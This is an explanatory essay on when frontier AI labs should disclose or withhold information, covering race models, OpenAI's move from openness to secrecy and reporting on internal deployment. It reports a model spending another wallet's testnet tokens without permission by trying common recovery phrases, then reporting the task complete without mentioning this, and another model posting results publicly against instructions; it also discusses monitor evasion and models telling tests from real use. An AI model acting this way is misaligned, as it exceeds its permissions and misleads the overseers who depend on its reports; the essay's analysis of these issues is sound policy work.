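# When AI labs should disclose and when they should keep secrets

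## What a lab can disclose, to whom and when

Artificial intelligence (AI) labs, the companies that train AI models, know a good deal about their models that nobody else does. They know which methods and data went into a model, what it can do, how it did in safety tests and how it has misbehaved. A lab can publish each of these things, share it with a few parties or keep it secret. Its disclosure policy sets what it reveals, to whom, when and in how much detail. These choices matter most for frontier developers, the labs whose models are among the most capable. Outsiders need information from them to check safety claims and prepare for new capabilities, but criminals, foreign intelligence services and competitors can also read anything they publish.

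A case from 2026 illustrates how the choice arises. On 26 June, an internal research model at OpenAI was updating a prototype for trading cryptocurrency. To finish, it needed funds on a test network whose tokens have no real-world value. OpenAI had given it no funded wallet and no permission to spend from any it found. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the model generated accounts from recovery phrases that developers commonly use, checked 362 addresses and spent tokens from one that held enough. It then reported the task complete without mentioning that the funds came from someone else's account. OpenAI discovered this 91 days later, on 25 September, and published its report in mid-October.

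On the day of such a discovery, a lab has to decide whom to tell and how much to say. Nobody has lost real money, so it could say nothing. It could also tell the owner of the wallet, a regulator, the outside organisation that tests its models, other labs whose models may do the same, or everyone. A bare statement that a model exceeded its permissions would reveal little sensitive information, but other labs would learn little from it. They would learn more from the model's reasoning log, which shows that the model considered whether it had permission and then judged the spending "acceptable". A full account would also reveal that the lab's monitoring had missed the event for three months, which is useful both to safety researchers and to anyone hoping to go unnoticed on the lab's systems.

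### Openness has many dimensions

An AI lab can be open in some ways and closed in others, though people often argue about openness as if it were a single choice. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, called openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees". A vector here is a list of separate quantities. A lab might publish most of its research, for example, but release little of its code and explain only some of its plans. Bostrom observed that the large companies of the time regularly presented their latest work at conferences but only sometimes released the code behind it. Even the most open of them could have gone further, for instance by putting always-on webcams and microphones in the lab so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings. No lab does that, so in practice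 each lab has to decide how open to be on each dimension.

Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, made a coarser distinction between technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, who sits on an ethics board). Following Bostrom, she held that sharing strategic information is probably good in both the short and the long run, while sharing technical information is good at first but may become harmful later by making the race between developers closer.

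A lab can decide separately whether to disclose each item only if disclosing one doesn't reveal another. Bostrom states this condition himself, and it often fails. For example, a lab that reports how it divides its computing power, to show how much AI research it has automated, may also reveal to competitors that it has begun a large new training run.

### What there is to disclose

Research papers and code let other scientists repeat the work and build on it. Publishing also helps the lab recruit, since researchers prefer employers who let them publish and build a reputation. But rivals can use published work without paying for the research, so labs hold back their algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods that make training or running a model cheaper or better. Krakovna thought papers and data were safer to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct working code from them. She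 also suggested publishing the code for a system's objective without the code that does the optimising, so that outsiders could see what the system optimises for but not how. She was writing before labs used models for machine-learning engineering, and turning a paper into working code has probably become easier since.

A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some labs release open weights, which anyone may download and the developer cannot recall. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts contributed to, open weights benefit researchers and firms that could never afford to train a leading model, people who adapt models to minority languages, and users who want to keep sensitive data on their own machines.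 They also benefit malicious users, who can strip out the safeguards and work where nobody monitors them. A lab can give some access without releasing the weights, by offering the model through an app, through a programming interface, or with the option of further training on a customer's own data. Even these options allow a rival to attempt distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities.

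Details of the training data help auditors work out why a model behaves as it does. They also bear directly on safety, since developers can filter out certain material before training to keep a model from learning about biological threats, for example. Authors could use these details to find out whether a lab had used their work without a licence, but rivals could use them to build similar models. Bengio and colleagues accept that labs have legitimate reasons to withhold this information, such as intellectual property and security, but note that withholding it can also conceal unlicensed copying.

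Disclosing what a model can do now and what capabilities the lab expects soon helps governments and everyone else to plan. It can also intensify a race between labs. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that competitors who learn that a lab has sharply shifted computing power towards internal use may feel compelled to speed up their own automated research. Bostrom mentions that a government with a clear view of capabilities can also see when it would need to step in and take control, which labs may like even less.

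Test results are the evidence behind such statements. Labs usually publish them in a system card, the report that accompanies a model and covers its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Customers, researchers and regulators can then hold the lab to these results, but attackers also learn from any result that shows which attacks succeeded. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use, so a model with a reassuring score may still have a dangerous capability that the test missed.

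Charnock and colleagues distinguish safety methods from the details of safeguards. Safety methods, in the sense of alignment practices, shape a model's general behaviour, for instance by training it against a written set of principles. Publishing them helps every other lab and generally reveals no specific weakness. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", provided it does not spill over too much into other kinds of information. Safeguards are the filters and monitors that catch particular violations, and a precise description of one would help someone get past it. A misaligned model (one whose behaviour conflicts with what its developers intend) could also use the description to evade its monitors.

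Keeping safeguards entirely secret also has a drawback, because insiders overlook flaws. Charnock and colleagues cite work by David Rein of METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Rein spent three weeks attacking part of the internal monitoring at Anthropic, another frontier developer, and found several new vulnerabilities.

Accounts of incidents help other labs that run similar systems, the people affected, and regulators who need to know how often incidents happen. They also give attackers hints and critics evidence to use against the lab. They cover only the incidents the lab has noticed. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported on 16 September that OpenAI had made six incidents public and was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. The wallet incident had happened almost twelve weeks earlier, but OpenAI did not find it until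 nine days after that report.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. If a lab discloses which tasks such models perform and how long they run without human steering, outsiders can estimate how bad an internal accident might be. Charnock and colleagues would give high priority to disclosing the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews. But competitors could use the same information to learn where in its workflow the lab has found models useful.

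Goals and governance are the least risky items on the list to disclose. They include a developer's safety framework, its published rules for testing for severe risks and responding to them. Bostrom argues that competitors who expect to share in a rival's success feel less pressure to cut corners on safety, so a lab that explains its aims credibly may reduce that pressure a little. Some details still call for discretion. A list of employees with access to an unreleased model would help the public judge how concentrated control is, but spies could use it to choose whom to approach.

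According to Bengio and colleagues, labs often withhold from outsiders the data they trained on, the safety problems they met during development, their internal test results, and any models more capable than those publicly available. Independent researchers cannot afford to rebuild a leading model to find out, since training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but there are still few outside checks on whether companies follow them, and no standard audit exists.

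### The audience

A lab can publish information or share it in confidence with a regulator, a third-party evaluator (an outside organisation that examines a developer's models or safety practices), selected defenders such as the people who maintain critical software, or rival labs.

These audiences differ in what they can do with the information. A regulator can order changes or impose penalties, so telling it can help the public but be uncomfortable for the lab. An evaluator usually has no such power but can test whether a lab's claims are true. Readers of a lab's report have little means of confirming it without access to the models themselves, as Charnock and colleagues concede. They point to an exercise in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Defenders need early access more than explanation, and a lab can provide it through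 a defender-first release, which gives them the model for a period before anyone else. A lab may have good reason to warn rivals about an incident, so that they can repair the same fault in their own systems, while telling them nothing about its training methods.

Charnock and colleagues favour publishing a general summary and sending the sensitive details to regulators and evaluators through secure channels. The public version is the fuller document with sensitive passages removed, or redacted. This deals fairly well with security worries. It does less to protect the lab from embarrassment, since a regulator may still find its practices inadequate, and the public has to rely on other people's judgement. Bostrom anticipated that technocrats might fear wide public debate about advanced AI would produce "more heat than light", while believers in direct democracy would answer that the stakes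 are too high to leave to programmers, executives and officials.

### The moment

A lab can disclose a problem when it first suspects it, once it has confirmed it, after it has fixed it, or years later. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a problem that the lab fixed before disclosing it. During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, staff saw failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring, restored limited access, and published its account on 20 July.

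A lab that is unsure about a disclosure keeps more options by waiting, because it can publish later but cannot take back what it has published. Model weights are the clearest example. Hosting sites can delete a model, which Bengio and colleagues think does hinder casual misuse, but a determined person will find a copy that someone downloaded earlier. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version. Similarly, a lab cannot take back a description of a safeguard once an attacker has read it.

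However, some information becomes less useful with time. A warning helps most before the next accident, and until OpenAI found and reported the wallet incident, other developers could not check their own models for the same behaviour.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two considerations trade off. Suppose that publication would do 10 units of good, with a one-in-five chance that someone would use it to do 40 units of harm. Publishing today is worth 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 2. The lab could instead wait until it knows whether the danger is real, and publish only if it is not. If the information keeps 90% of its value in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, and the lab should wait. If the information is instead a warning that is just as dangerous but keeps only 20% of its value, waiting is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and the lab should publish at once.

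This calculation holds only if the secret stays secret during the wait, and thieves may take it or employees may leak it. IT Brief New Zealand reported that in the July case, the model posted results to a public code repository after OpenAI had told it to report them only internally. Others may also get the same capability another way, such as through a rival's model, a stolen copy or independent development. The easier that is, the less a lab protects by staying silent.

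### Four conditions that change the answer

The effect of a disclosure depends on how far AI has developed, because a method that was harmless with weak models may be dangerous with strong ones. It also depends on the threat model, a statement of who might exploit information or a system, what they want and what they are able to do. A detail that would be worthless to a well-funded spy agency may be just what an amateur lacks. The company's goals matter too, since a lab that mainly wants other developers to avoid its mistakes will say more about a misbehaving model than one that mainly wants to protect its sales. The law may require a lab to report an incident by a fixed date, but it may also protect a trade secret, which is information that is commercially valuable because the company keeps it secret.

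## How closeness to advanced AI changes the case for publishing research

A method that was safe to publish in 2016 may need to be kept secret ten years later, even if nobody could misuse the method itself. Bostrom explained why in a 2016 technical report and again in the 2017 paper. He was concerned about the period just before someone builds AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything, when the leading developer may need time to make its system safe. Publishing can use up that time by helping rivals catch up, but only if the method would otherwise still have been secret.

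### Publish early, withhold late

Secret methods rarely stay secret for long, because researchers change employers and other groups working on the same problems eventually find the method or an equivalent. If advanced AI is far enough away, everyone will know the method by the final stage of its development, whether or not the lab publishes it. Publishing then gives up no advantage the lab would still have had at that stage, and it lets everyone else use the method sooner.

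Suppose, with invented numbers, that rivals would need two years to rediscover a lab's method. If the final stage of AI development is ten years off, publishing today gives them the method two years sooner but probably changes little about what each lab knows by then. If the final stage is one year off, rivals would enter it without the method unless the lab published, so publishing would give up the lab's advantage when it matters most.

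At the late stage, Bostrom expects openness to bring competitors closer together. Once developers share the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stand near the front. A developer with a narrow lead cannot pause without losing it. Bostrom imagines a team that needs six months to design and test its controls after the rest of the system works. With a two-year lead it can do this work, but with a two-month lead it must skip the work or let a less careful rival overtake it. A narrow lead also rules out a safe system that performs worse, such as one that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Having more competitors near the front also makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

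A lab might therefore start open and close later, which would collect the early benefits and avoid the late costs.

Each half of this argument has a weak point. Early publication may have effects that last beyond the point when rivals would have learned the method anyway, because a rival that gets it two years sooner can spend those years hiring, earning money and building the next method. Bostrom grants that openness may speed up AI development and leave less time to prepare, but he expects a marginal increase in openness to have a modest effect. The effect would presumably be larger for a lab that produces a big share of the field's results. Late-stage secrecy shuts out people who could improve safety. Developers get more objective feedback on performance than on safety, so they can fool themselves more easily about safety, and outside criticism may help safety work most.

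### Why temporary openness is a weak promise

Many people favour openness because they fear that one company will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. A lab that is permanently bound to publish everything gives them some protection. Bostrom notes, as an objection to his own proposal, that a lab that keeps the option of closing later has made no credible promise to share, since it can stop when it has the most to lose by sharing.

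The lab could try to make its openness permanent, through commitments that are hard to reverse or a strong culture of publishing. That would also ease the pressure on competitors to cut corners. But to make the promise credible, the lab would have to give up the option of secrecy and go on publishing through the final stage, which would keep the race close when it most needs a lead.

The leading lab could promise to share the benefits by means other than publishing research. Bostrom mentions cross-holdings of stock and joint research ventures. A competitor that owns part of the leading lab gains from its success without seeing its code. Such arrangements do less for the general public, who own no shares, and Bostrom does not work out how large they would have to be.

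He adds in a note that starting open may have a hidden drawback. If a closed lab can open up more easily than an open lab can close, a lab that starts open gives up a valuable option. Closing does seem likely to be harder, since researchers who joined to publish may leave when the lab stops them, and take what they know with them.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

Bostrom's late-stage argument is about sharing methods. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already used a mathematical model to study the narrower case in which competitors learn only how capable the others are.

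In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, there is a disaster, which everyone values at 0. A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but almost any team can win by taking enough risk when μ is small.

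Armstrong and colleagues then look for the equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. They consider three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows every team's. The case of two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1 shows how the conditions differ.

If neither team knows anything about who is ahead, each expects to win half the time. Giving up one percentage point of safety would raise a team's chance of winning by half a point, but it would also make the team's AI one point more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to go below full safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

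If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability. A strong team expects to win even if it is careful, while a weak one takes more risk to improve its chances. The more capable team still always wins, so the winner is dangerous only when both teams are weak. The average risk of disaster is 33%.

When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the gap between the teams. If the gap is 0.2 and the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing a level just below 0.3. The rival would do so, because it values a loss at nothing and therefore prefers a 30% chance of success. The leader has to lower its own safety to 0.2, where the rival can no longer gain by undercutting it. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The average risk is 42%.

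Public information does not make every race worse. With capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0, it raises the risk from 40% to 80%, because the teams discover that they are nearly level. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, it lowers the risk from 10% to zero, because the weaker team can see that it has no chance and the leader can relax. On average the near-ties do more damage in this example, but other values give other answers:

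| Two teams | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the last row, sharing information about capabilities makes the race safer than keeping it private. The paper's summary, that more information means more danger, is therefore too strong, but its discussion includes the exception that public information can be safer when μ and enmity are both low.

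The rule for the public case also quantifies Bostrom's point about methods. If the gap is 0.6 and enmity is 1, the risk of disaster is 40%. If the leader publishes a method that halves the gap, the risk rises to 70%. However, Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries can reduce enmity, and that secrecy can hinder trust. If the same publication also halved enmity, the risk would stay at 40%. In this model, publishing a late result raises the risk only if it shrinks the gap by a larger proportion than it reduces enmity, and nobody has measured either effect for AI labs.

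### Adding luck to the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the team with the best score always wins, however small its lead. Research seldom works like that. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the set-up but replaces the teams with two states and adds luck. If one state's score exceeds the other's by d, its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d)), where m is called decisiveness. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time when m is 1 and 88% of the time when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the chance that the state with the higher score wins approaches 100%, as in the older model.

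A state gains less by cutting safety when decisiveness (m) is low, because luck then plays a larger part in who wins. When two states are level, giving up 0.04 of safety raises a state's chance of winning by about ten percentage points if m is 10, but by only one point if m is 1.

Whether public or private information about capabilities is riskier can depend on decisiveness (m). In a simulation with high enmity (0.9) and a maximum capability of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found public information riskier when m was above roughly 6 and private information riskier below that. As decisiveness falls, two states that know they are equally capable soon stop racing to the bottom, while a state that knows only its own weakness is slower to become careful. The researchers expect decisiveness to be low early in research or in a new field, and high near the end or when a technology builds on an existing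 one. They conclude that openness about capabilities reduces risk early and increases it late. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion about sharing methods, but for a different reason.

Whether the effect is positive or negative therefore depends on enmity and on how much skill counts, and, when luck plays a part, also on how reliably a small lead wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues also examined what happens if the losing side can cause a disaster too, for instance through its own tests. Each side then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, and risk rises under all three information conditions.

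Cold War history illustrates the model. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Believing it was behind, the United States built missiles fast. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Truthful disclosure might have prevented some of that race. But disclosure can also speed up a race, as the launch of the Sputnik satellite did in 1957 when it proved that the two countries were close and pushed the American government to hurry. These examples make the mechanisms believable, but they were chosen to fit the model and cannot show how often each mechanism operates.

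A more serious limitation of both models for a lab's disclosure policy is that they assume outside circumstances determine who knows what. A real lab chooses what to reveal, and its rivals can draw conclusions from its silence. A lab can also publish its methods while hiding its capabilities, or the reverse, but neither model includes these options.

### How OpenAI moved from open to closed

OpenAI is the obvious test of the advice to start open and close later, because it began with a public promise of openness and its founders' emails have since come out in court. On 11 December 2015, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a non-profit whose researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code". It said it would share any patents with the world and wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed as possible. It also admitted that it was hard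 to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

The founders had reservations about openness even before the launch. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of their correspondence, includes a message of 20 November 2015 in which Sam Altman told Elon Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. Three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded a warning that open-sourcing AI could be dangerous. According to Internal Tech Emails, it was signed "Demis", evidently Demis Hassabis, who led the competing lab DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied on 2 January 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not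 share the science", to which Musk answered "Yup".

Sutskever's email sets out almost exactly the same schedule as Bostrom's technical report, which was written in the same year. But Sutskever gave a different reason for the open phase, calling sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted the email in its public reply to a lawsuit by Musk, but ended the quotation just before those words. The company also posted copies of the emails, and VentureBeat printed the full sentence.

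Bostrom's credibility objection fully applies here. People who read the founding statement in 2015 could not have known that its authors expected to back out of part of it. The founders were somewhat franker a few months later. In March 2016 Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer, drafted an answer for a fact checker at *Wired* which said that giving research away was best in the short term but perhaps not later, while OpenAI would always give away the benefits. This replaced a promise to share research, which outsiders could check by seeing whether papers appeared, with a promise to share benefits, which they could not check for many years.

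GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, was the first prominent test. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the trained model because of possible malicious uses, and released a much smaller version. MIT Technology Review reported that this version was 8% of the full size and the next was about a quarter. In August, OpenAI released a version about half the full size, while selected research institutions studied the full model. It planned to release the full model a few months later unless its partners' findings or evidence of misuse gave it reason not to, and it did so in November.

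By August, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had already released. Other developers released larger models before the final release, and OpenAI explained that it kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. The delay gave researchers some months to study how well people could detect the model's output, but it cannot have kept the capability from any competent group for long.

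GPT-2 is weak evidence about Bostrom's late stage, however. OpenAI was worried about forgers and propagandists, so it withheld the weights, the training code and the full dataset but published a technical paper. A lab protecting its lead over other labs would do roughly the reverse, since the paper was what those labs needed. The digital-rights group EFF thought OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold anything, and criticised it for hinting at dangers without backing up the claim.

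The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training computation, dataset or training method. OpenAI cited competition and the safety implications of large models. It planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

Bostrom's argument supports the change from withholding weights to withholding methods as AI advances, but any company would also make that change once its methods were worth a lot of money. OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, and that by late that year its leaders had decided to create a for-profit entity. Its need for money grew as advanced AI came closer, so we can't use the timing of the secrecy to distinguish between the two motives.

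What a lab keeps publishing might help a little in telling safety motives from commercial ones. A lab that withholds research for safety reasons should still share its safety methods, and OpenAI does publish some of its own. *Hello World* introduces an OpenAI blog for alignment research that is too early or too narrow for a full paper. But a purely commercial lab might do the same, because safety methods are often worth less to competitors than training methods are, and publishing them still attracts researchers.

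### How a lab could tell which stage it is in

Bostrom's advice depends on how close advanced AI is, which nobody knows, and expert forecasts are a poor guide. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues used language models as an example of hype that could needlessly intensify a race. They cited a survey in which experts on average gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every job by 2060. Labs have since started using language models in their own research. The survey's date may still prove right, but a lab that had based its publication policy on it would have expected AI to stay at an early stage for decades and missed this change, which matters a good deal for secrecy.

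It is more useful for a lab to judge each method separately. To do so, it needs to know how long the method would stay secret, how soon the final stage might begin, and how much a small lead would be worth then. AI that does AI research affects all three.

As AI becomes more advanced, research secrets probably last less time. Five groups rebuilt GPT-2 within about six months, using its paper but little help from AI. Today's models can help a rival turn a hint into working code. A lab could measure how long a method would stay secret by asking a team that doesn't know it to reproduce it, using only published work and the models that competitors can use. If the team succeeds in three weeks, keeping the method secret achieves almost nothing. If the team still hasn't succeeded after a year, the secret may well last into the final stage.

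AI research by AI may also bring the final stage closer. If so, both timelines shorten and the lab has to compare them. The facts about internal deployment that Charnock and colleagues want labs to disclose would also be warning signs for the lab itself, but they can mislead on their own. Models may write most of the code while research goes no faster, because experiments have to wait for computing power or for people to decide what to try. The time between useful results is a better sign, if the lab can measure it.

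The history of the atomic bomb suggests that one sign of decisiveness is being able to forecast the remaining work. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in 1939 and 1940 estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. American scientists began to conceal their results around 1940, as success came to look more likely. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the American government to forecast how long the remaining work would take. The equivalent for an AI lab is being able to predict what an investment will buy. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 report that it had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with a thousandth of the computing power or less. By that measure, part of AI development was already fairly decisive in 2023, though predicting a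 test score is much easier than predicting when AI will be able to do a researcher's whole job.

Training a leading model is so expensive that only a handful of well-funded competitors could use most published methods to build one. Methods that make training much cheaper are the exception because they increase the number of competitors, which worried Bostrom. Labs should probably stop publishing these methods before other algorithmic secrets.

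There is also recent evidence that a developer needs spare time late in the process. In July 2026, OpenAI described how it had paused use of its long-running model. The company could build the missing tests only after the model existed, which is the situation Bostrom had in mind when he imagined six months of extra work on controls. A pause in limited internal use is a small sacrifice, however, and a developer with a rival two months behind might find a longer one very hard to accept.

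These signs suggest that labs should already keep some methods secret, as they would in the final stage. They do not justify keeping everything secret, because rivals will rediscover many methods quickly and safety techniques help whichever lab is ahead. A lab is also a biased judge of how near the final stage is, because believing it is near lets the lab feel justified in keeping profitable methods to itself. Bostrom remarks that most groups will regard themselves as exceptionally altruistic and safety-oriented whether or not they are. Outsiders can hardly correct this bias while labs withhold their most capable models, because the public models may make the final stage look further off than it is.

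## What to disclose during internal use, at release and after an incident

Often only a lab's own staff can use its most capable model, so outsiders depend on the lab to tell them how far AI has come. The information they need changes over the model's life, as does the harm that disclosing it could do.

In a hypothetical case, a lab finishes training a model in January and discovers that it is unusually good at programming and at finding security flaws. The lab's researchers use the model to build its successor. In June, the lab also releases the original model to customers, and in September, during a test, it gets into another company's computer system.

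### Why internal use is the hardest point

Between January and June, outsiders need to know that the model exists, roughly how much better it is than anything on sale, what work it does and what would stop it if it misbehaved. They can find out almost none of this themselves, because customers, academics and journalists can't try the model. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, President Trump asked developers in June 2026 to give the federal government voluntary access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. On that schedule, even officials might not see the invented model until May, after it had spent four months working on its successor.

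The model is also most worth stealing during these months. A thief who takes a model that has been on sale for months is still months behind. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) points out that a foreign state that wants to catch up with the leading lab has to steal the internal model while it is new. Theft also spares that state the cost of training and the need for chips that the United States tries to keep from its adversaries. A model that can do AI research is worth even more, since the thief could use it to build the next one. Saboteurs have a similar motive, because tampering with a model that helps train others might corrupt those models too.

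Labs have not always guarded these models well. Delaney and Acharya report that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. They also cite a five-level security scale from the research institute RAND, on which level 1 deters hobbyists and level 5 would hold off the most capable attackers. Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with level 2.

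A thief would learn little from the facts that outsiders most need, which weakens the case for saying nothing until June. Any competent intelligence service already assumes that a leading lab has a better model than the ones it sells. The service might use the announcement of a large jump in ability to decide when to attempt a theft, which is a real risk. But it would gain far more from knowing where the weights are stored, who can reach them and how the monitoring works, and the public has no use for those details. The public's need to know therefore outweighs the danger of theft for the model's existence, its general abilities and the kind of work it does, but not for most of the rest.

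Anthropic made roughly this division with its Mythos model. According to Charnock and colleagues, it published detailed test results and disclosed a large jump in cyber capabilities before releasing the model. Delaney and Acharya suggest using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in part by giving security firms early access. The rest of society can use those months to prepare only if someone has told people what the model can do.

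### Four kinds of information about internal models

Charnock and colleagues describe in some detail what a lab should report about such models. Their definition of internal deployment covers any model that does work shaping the lab's own research, development or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models. Most earlier definitions covered only models that nobody outside the company could use. Under those earlier definitions, the invented model would drop out of the lab's reports in June, although it would still be building its successor.

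They sort the information into four categories, each with its own risk and remedy:

| Category | Example questions | Main risks of answering | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How does the model differ from the public ones? What share of internal computing goes to it? | Reveals research strategy; may speed up rivals | Short delay before publication; general figures; exact ones in confidence |
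| Usage | What tasks does it do? How long does it run without human steering? | Reveals working methods; draws criticism | Public summary; details to trusted third parties |
| Safety mitigations | What monitors it? Has the lab tried to fool the monitors? | Shows attackers the weak points | Redacted public account; secure transfer of the rest |
| Governance | Which uses does the lab forbid? Who has access? | Exposes poor internal processes | Public summary; confidential outside review |

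The question about computing power is the most delicate. Charnock and colleagues ask what share of the computing power a lab uses to run models internally goes to models doing privileged work, averaged over the month before the report. A rising share suggests that AI is taking over more of the research. The figure also helps outsiders estimate what the models can do, since a model often performs better with more computing power to work through a problem.

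Competitors can draw the same conclusions. Suppose a lab reports that the share has risen from 20% to 60% in three months. A rival might decide that the lab has begun to automate its research in earnest, and shift its own computing power to such work before it has adequate monitoring. The rival could be wrong, because the share might have risen due to a large batch of safety tests, which also count as privileged work.

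Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing normalised or general figures, so that nobody can tell how much computing power the lab has. This probably doesn't help much with the race, because the figure is already a share and a worried rival needs only to see it change. They also suggest that the lab give figures that could intensify competition only to regulators or to third parties bound to confidentiality, which suits the problem better.

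Disclosing test scores carries less risk, but the scores may be less informative to outsiders than they seem. Charnock and colleagues want labs to report results on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of tasks in AI research and software engineering, because forecasters use them to judge how close models are to working independently. They admit that both are hard to run reliably and that the best models may soon score too high to be told apart. A plain statement that the internal model can do certain things the public one can't would stay useful for longer.

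Embarrassment, as much as secrecy, keeps labs from disclosing how they use their models internally. A lab that lets a model work for days without human direction, or merges most of its changes without reading them, can expect criticism if it says so. Charnock and colleagues reply that finding a dangerous practice early is in the lab's own interest, which is true if the lab intends to fix it. On governance, they concede that pressure to publish could discourage labs from looking closely at their own practices, because a lab need not report what it has never examined. They also warn that a lab could excuse its weak rules by pointing to a competitor whose published rules are weaker.

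Some evidence suggests that confidential sharing helps labs improve their safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in Britain and the United States access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen what users ask and what a model answers. The testers found several ways to get past the classifiers, and the labs used the findings to strengthen them.

Charnock and colleagues would have a lab start by disclosing four things that they think bring large benefits at little risk: which worrying behaviours it watches for and how it plans to respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safety measures are in place, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

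They would have labs report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. A separate periodic report suits this better than a section in a system card, because labs publish a card only when they release something. The lab in the example would publish its card in June, and readers would learn only then about five months of past internal use. Work that didn't contribute to a specific release might never be reported.

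A significant change is harder to define. Charnock and colleagues discuss requiring a new report whenever something invalidates the lab's safety case, its published argument that a use is safe. If little has changed, the lab can mostly reaffirm the old argument in a few pages. But the lab decides whether its argument still holds, and it may be tempted to say so when a new report would be awkward. A fixed date is cruder, but outsiders can see whether the lab has missed it.

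### Reporting on AI's part in building new models

The Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants to make some of this disclosure compulsory. Its proposed framework would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, so that the government can look more closely at AI's role in that work (DiMolfetta, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 26 October 2026).

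Americans for Responsible Innovation had already described a system of this kind in August. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) borrows from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges, which file a report each quarter and another when something important happens. A covered developer would report quarterly on the automation of its AI research, and again within four business days of discovering a material change. The requirement would apply only to companies that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

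Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a separate reporting system for automated research, but not for the other dangers its plan covers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Faster research could speed up progress in all of those areas, and do so faster than the government is scheduled to revise its safety standards. People also tend to supervise less of the work as machines do more of it, so if the government waits to ask for reports, there may be less human oversight to report on. Nobody knows whether AI that improves AI will accelerate without limit or stall, and the evidence is accumulating inside companies that have reasons to keep it private.

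The filings would rely on figures an auditor can check, above all the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each part of the research. A lab's own estimate of how many researcher hours its models replace would only supplement them. The lab would also report how many of the models' outputs a human reviewed, and whether that review could have changed anything. A reviewer who approves hundreds of changes an hour can't assess any of them properly, so the group asks whether reviewers can still keep up with the volume and speed of the work, and whether people can step in before the lab uses the results.

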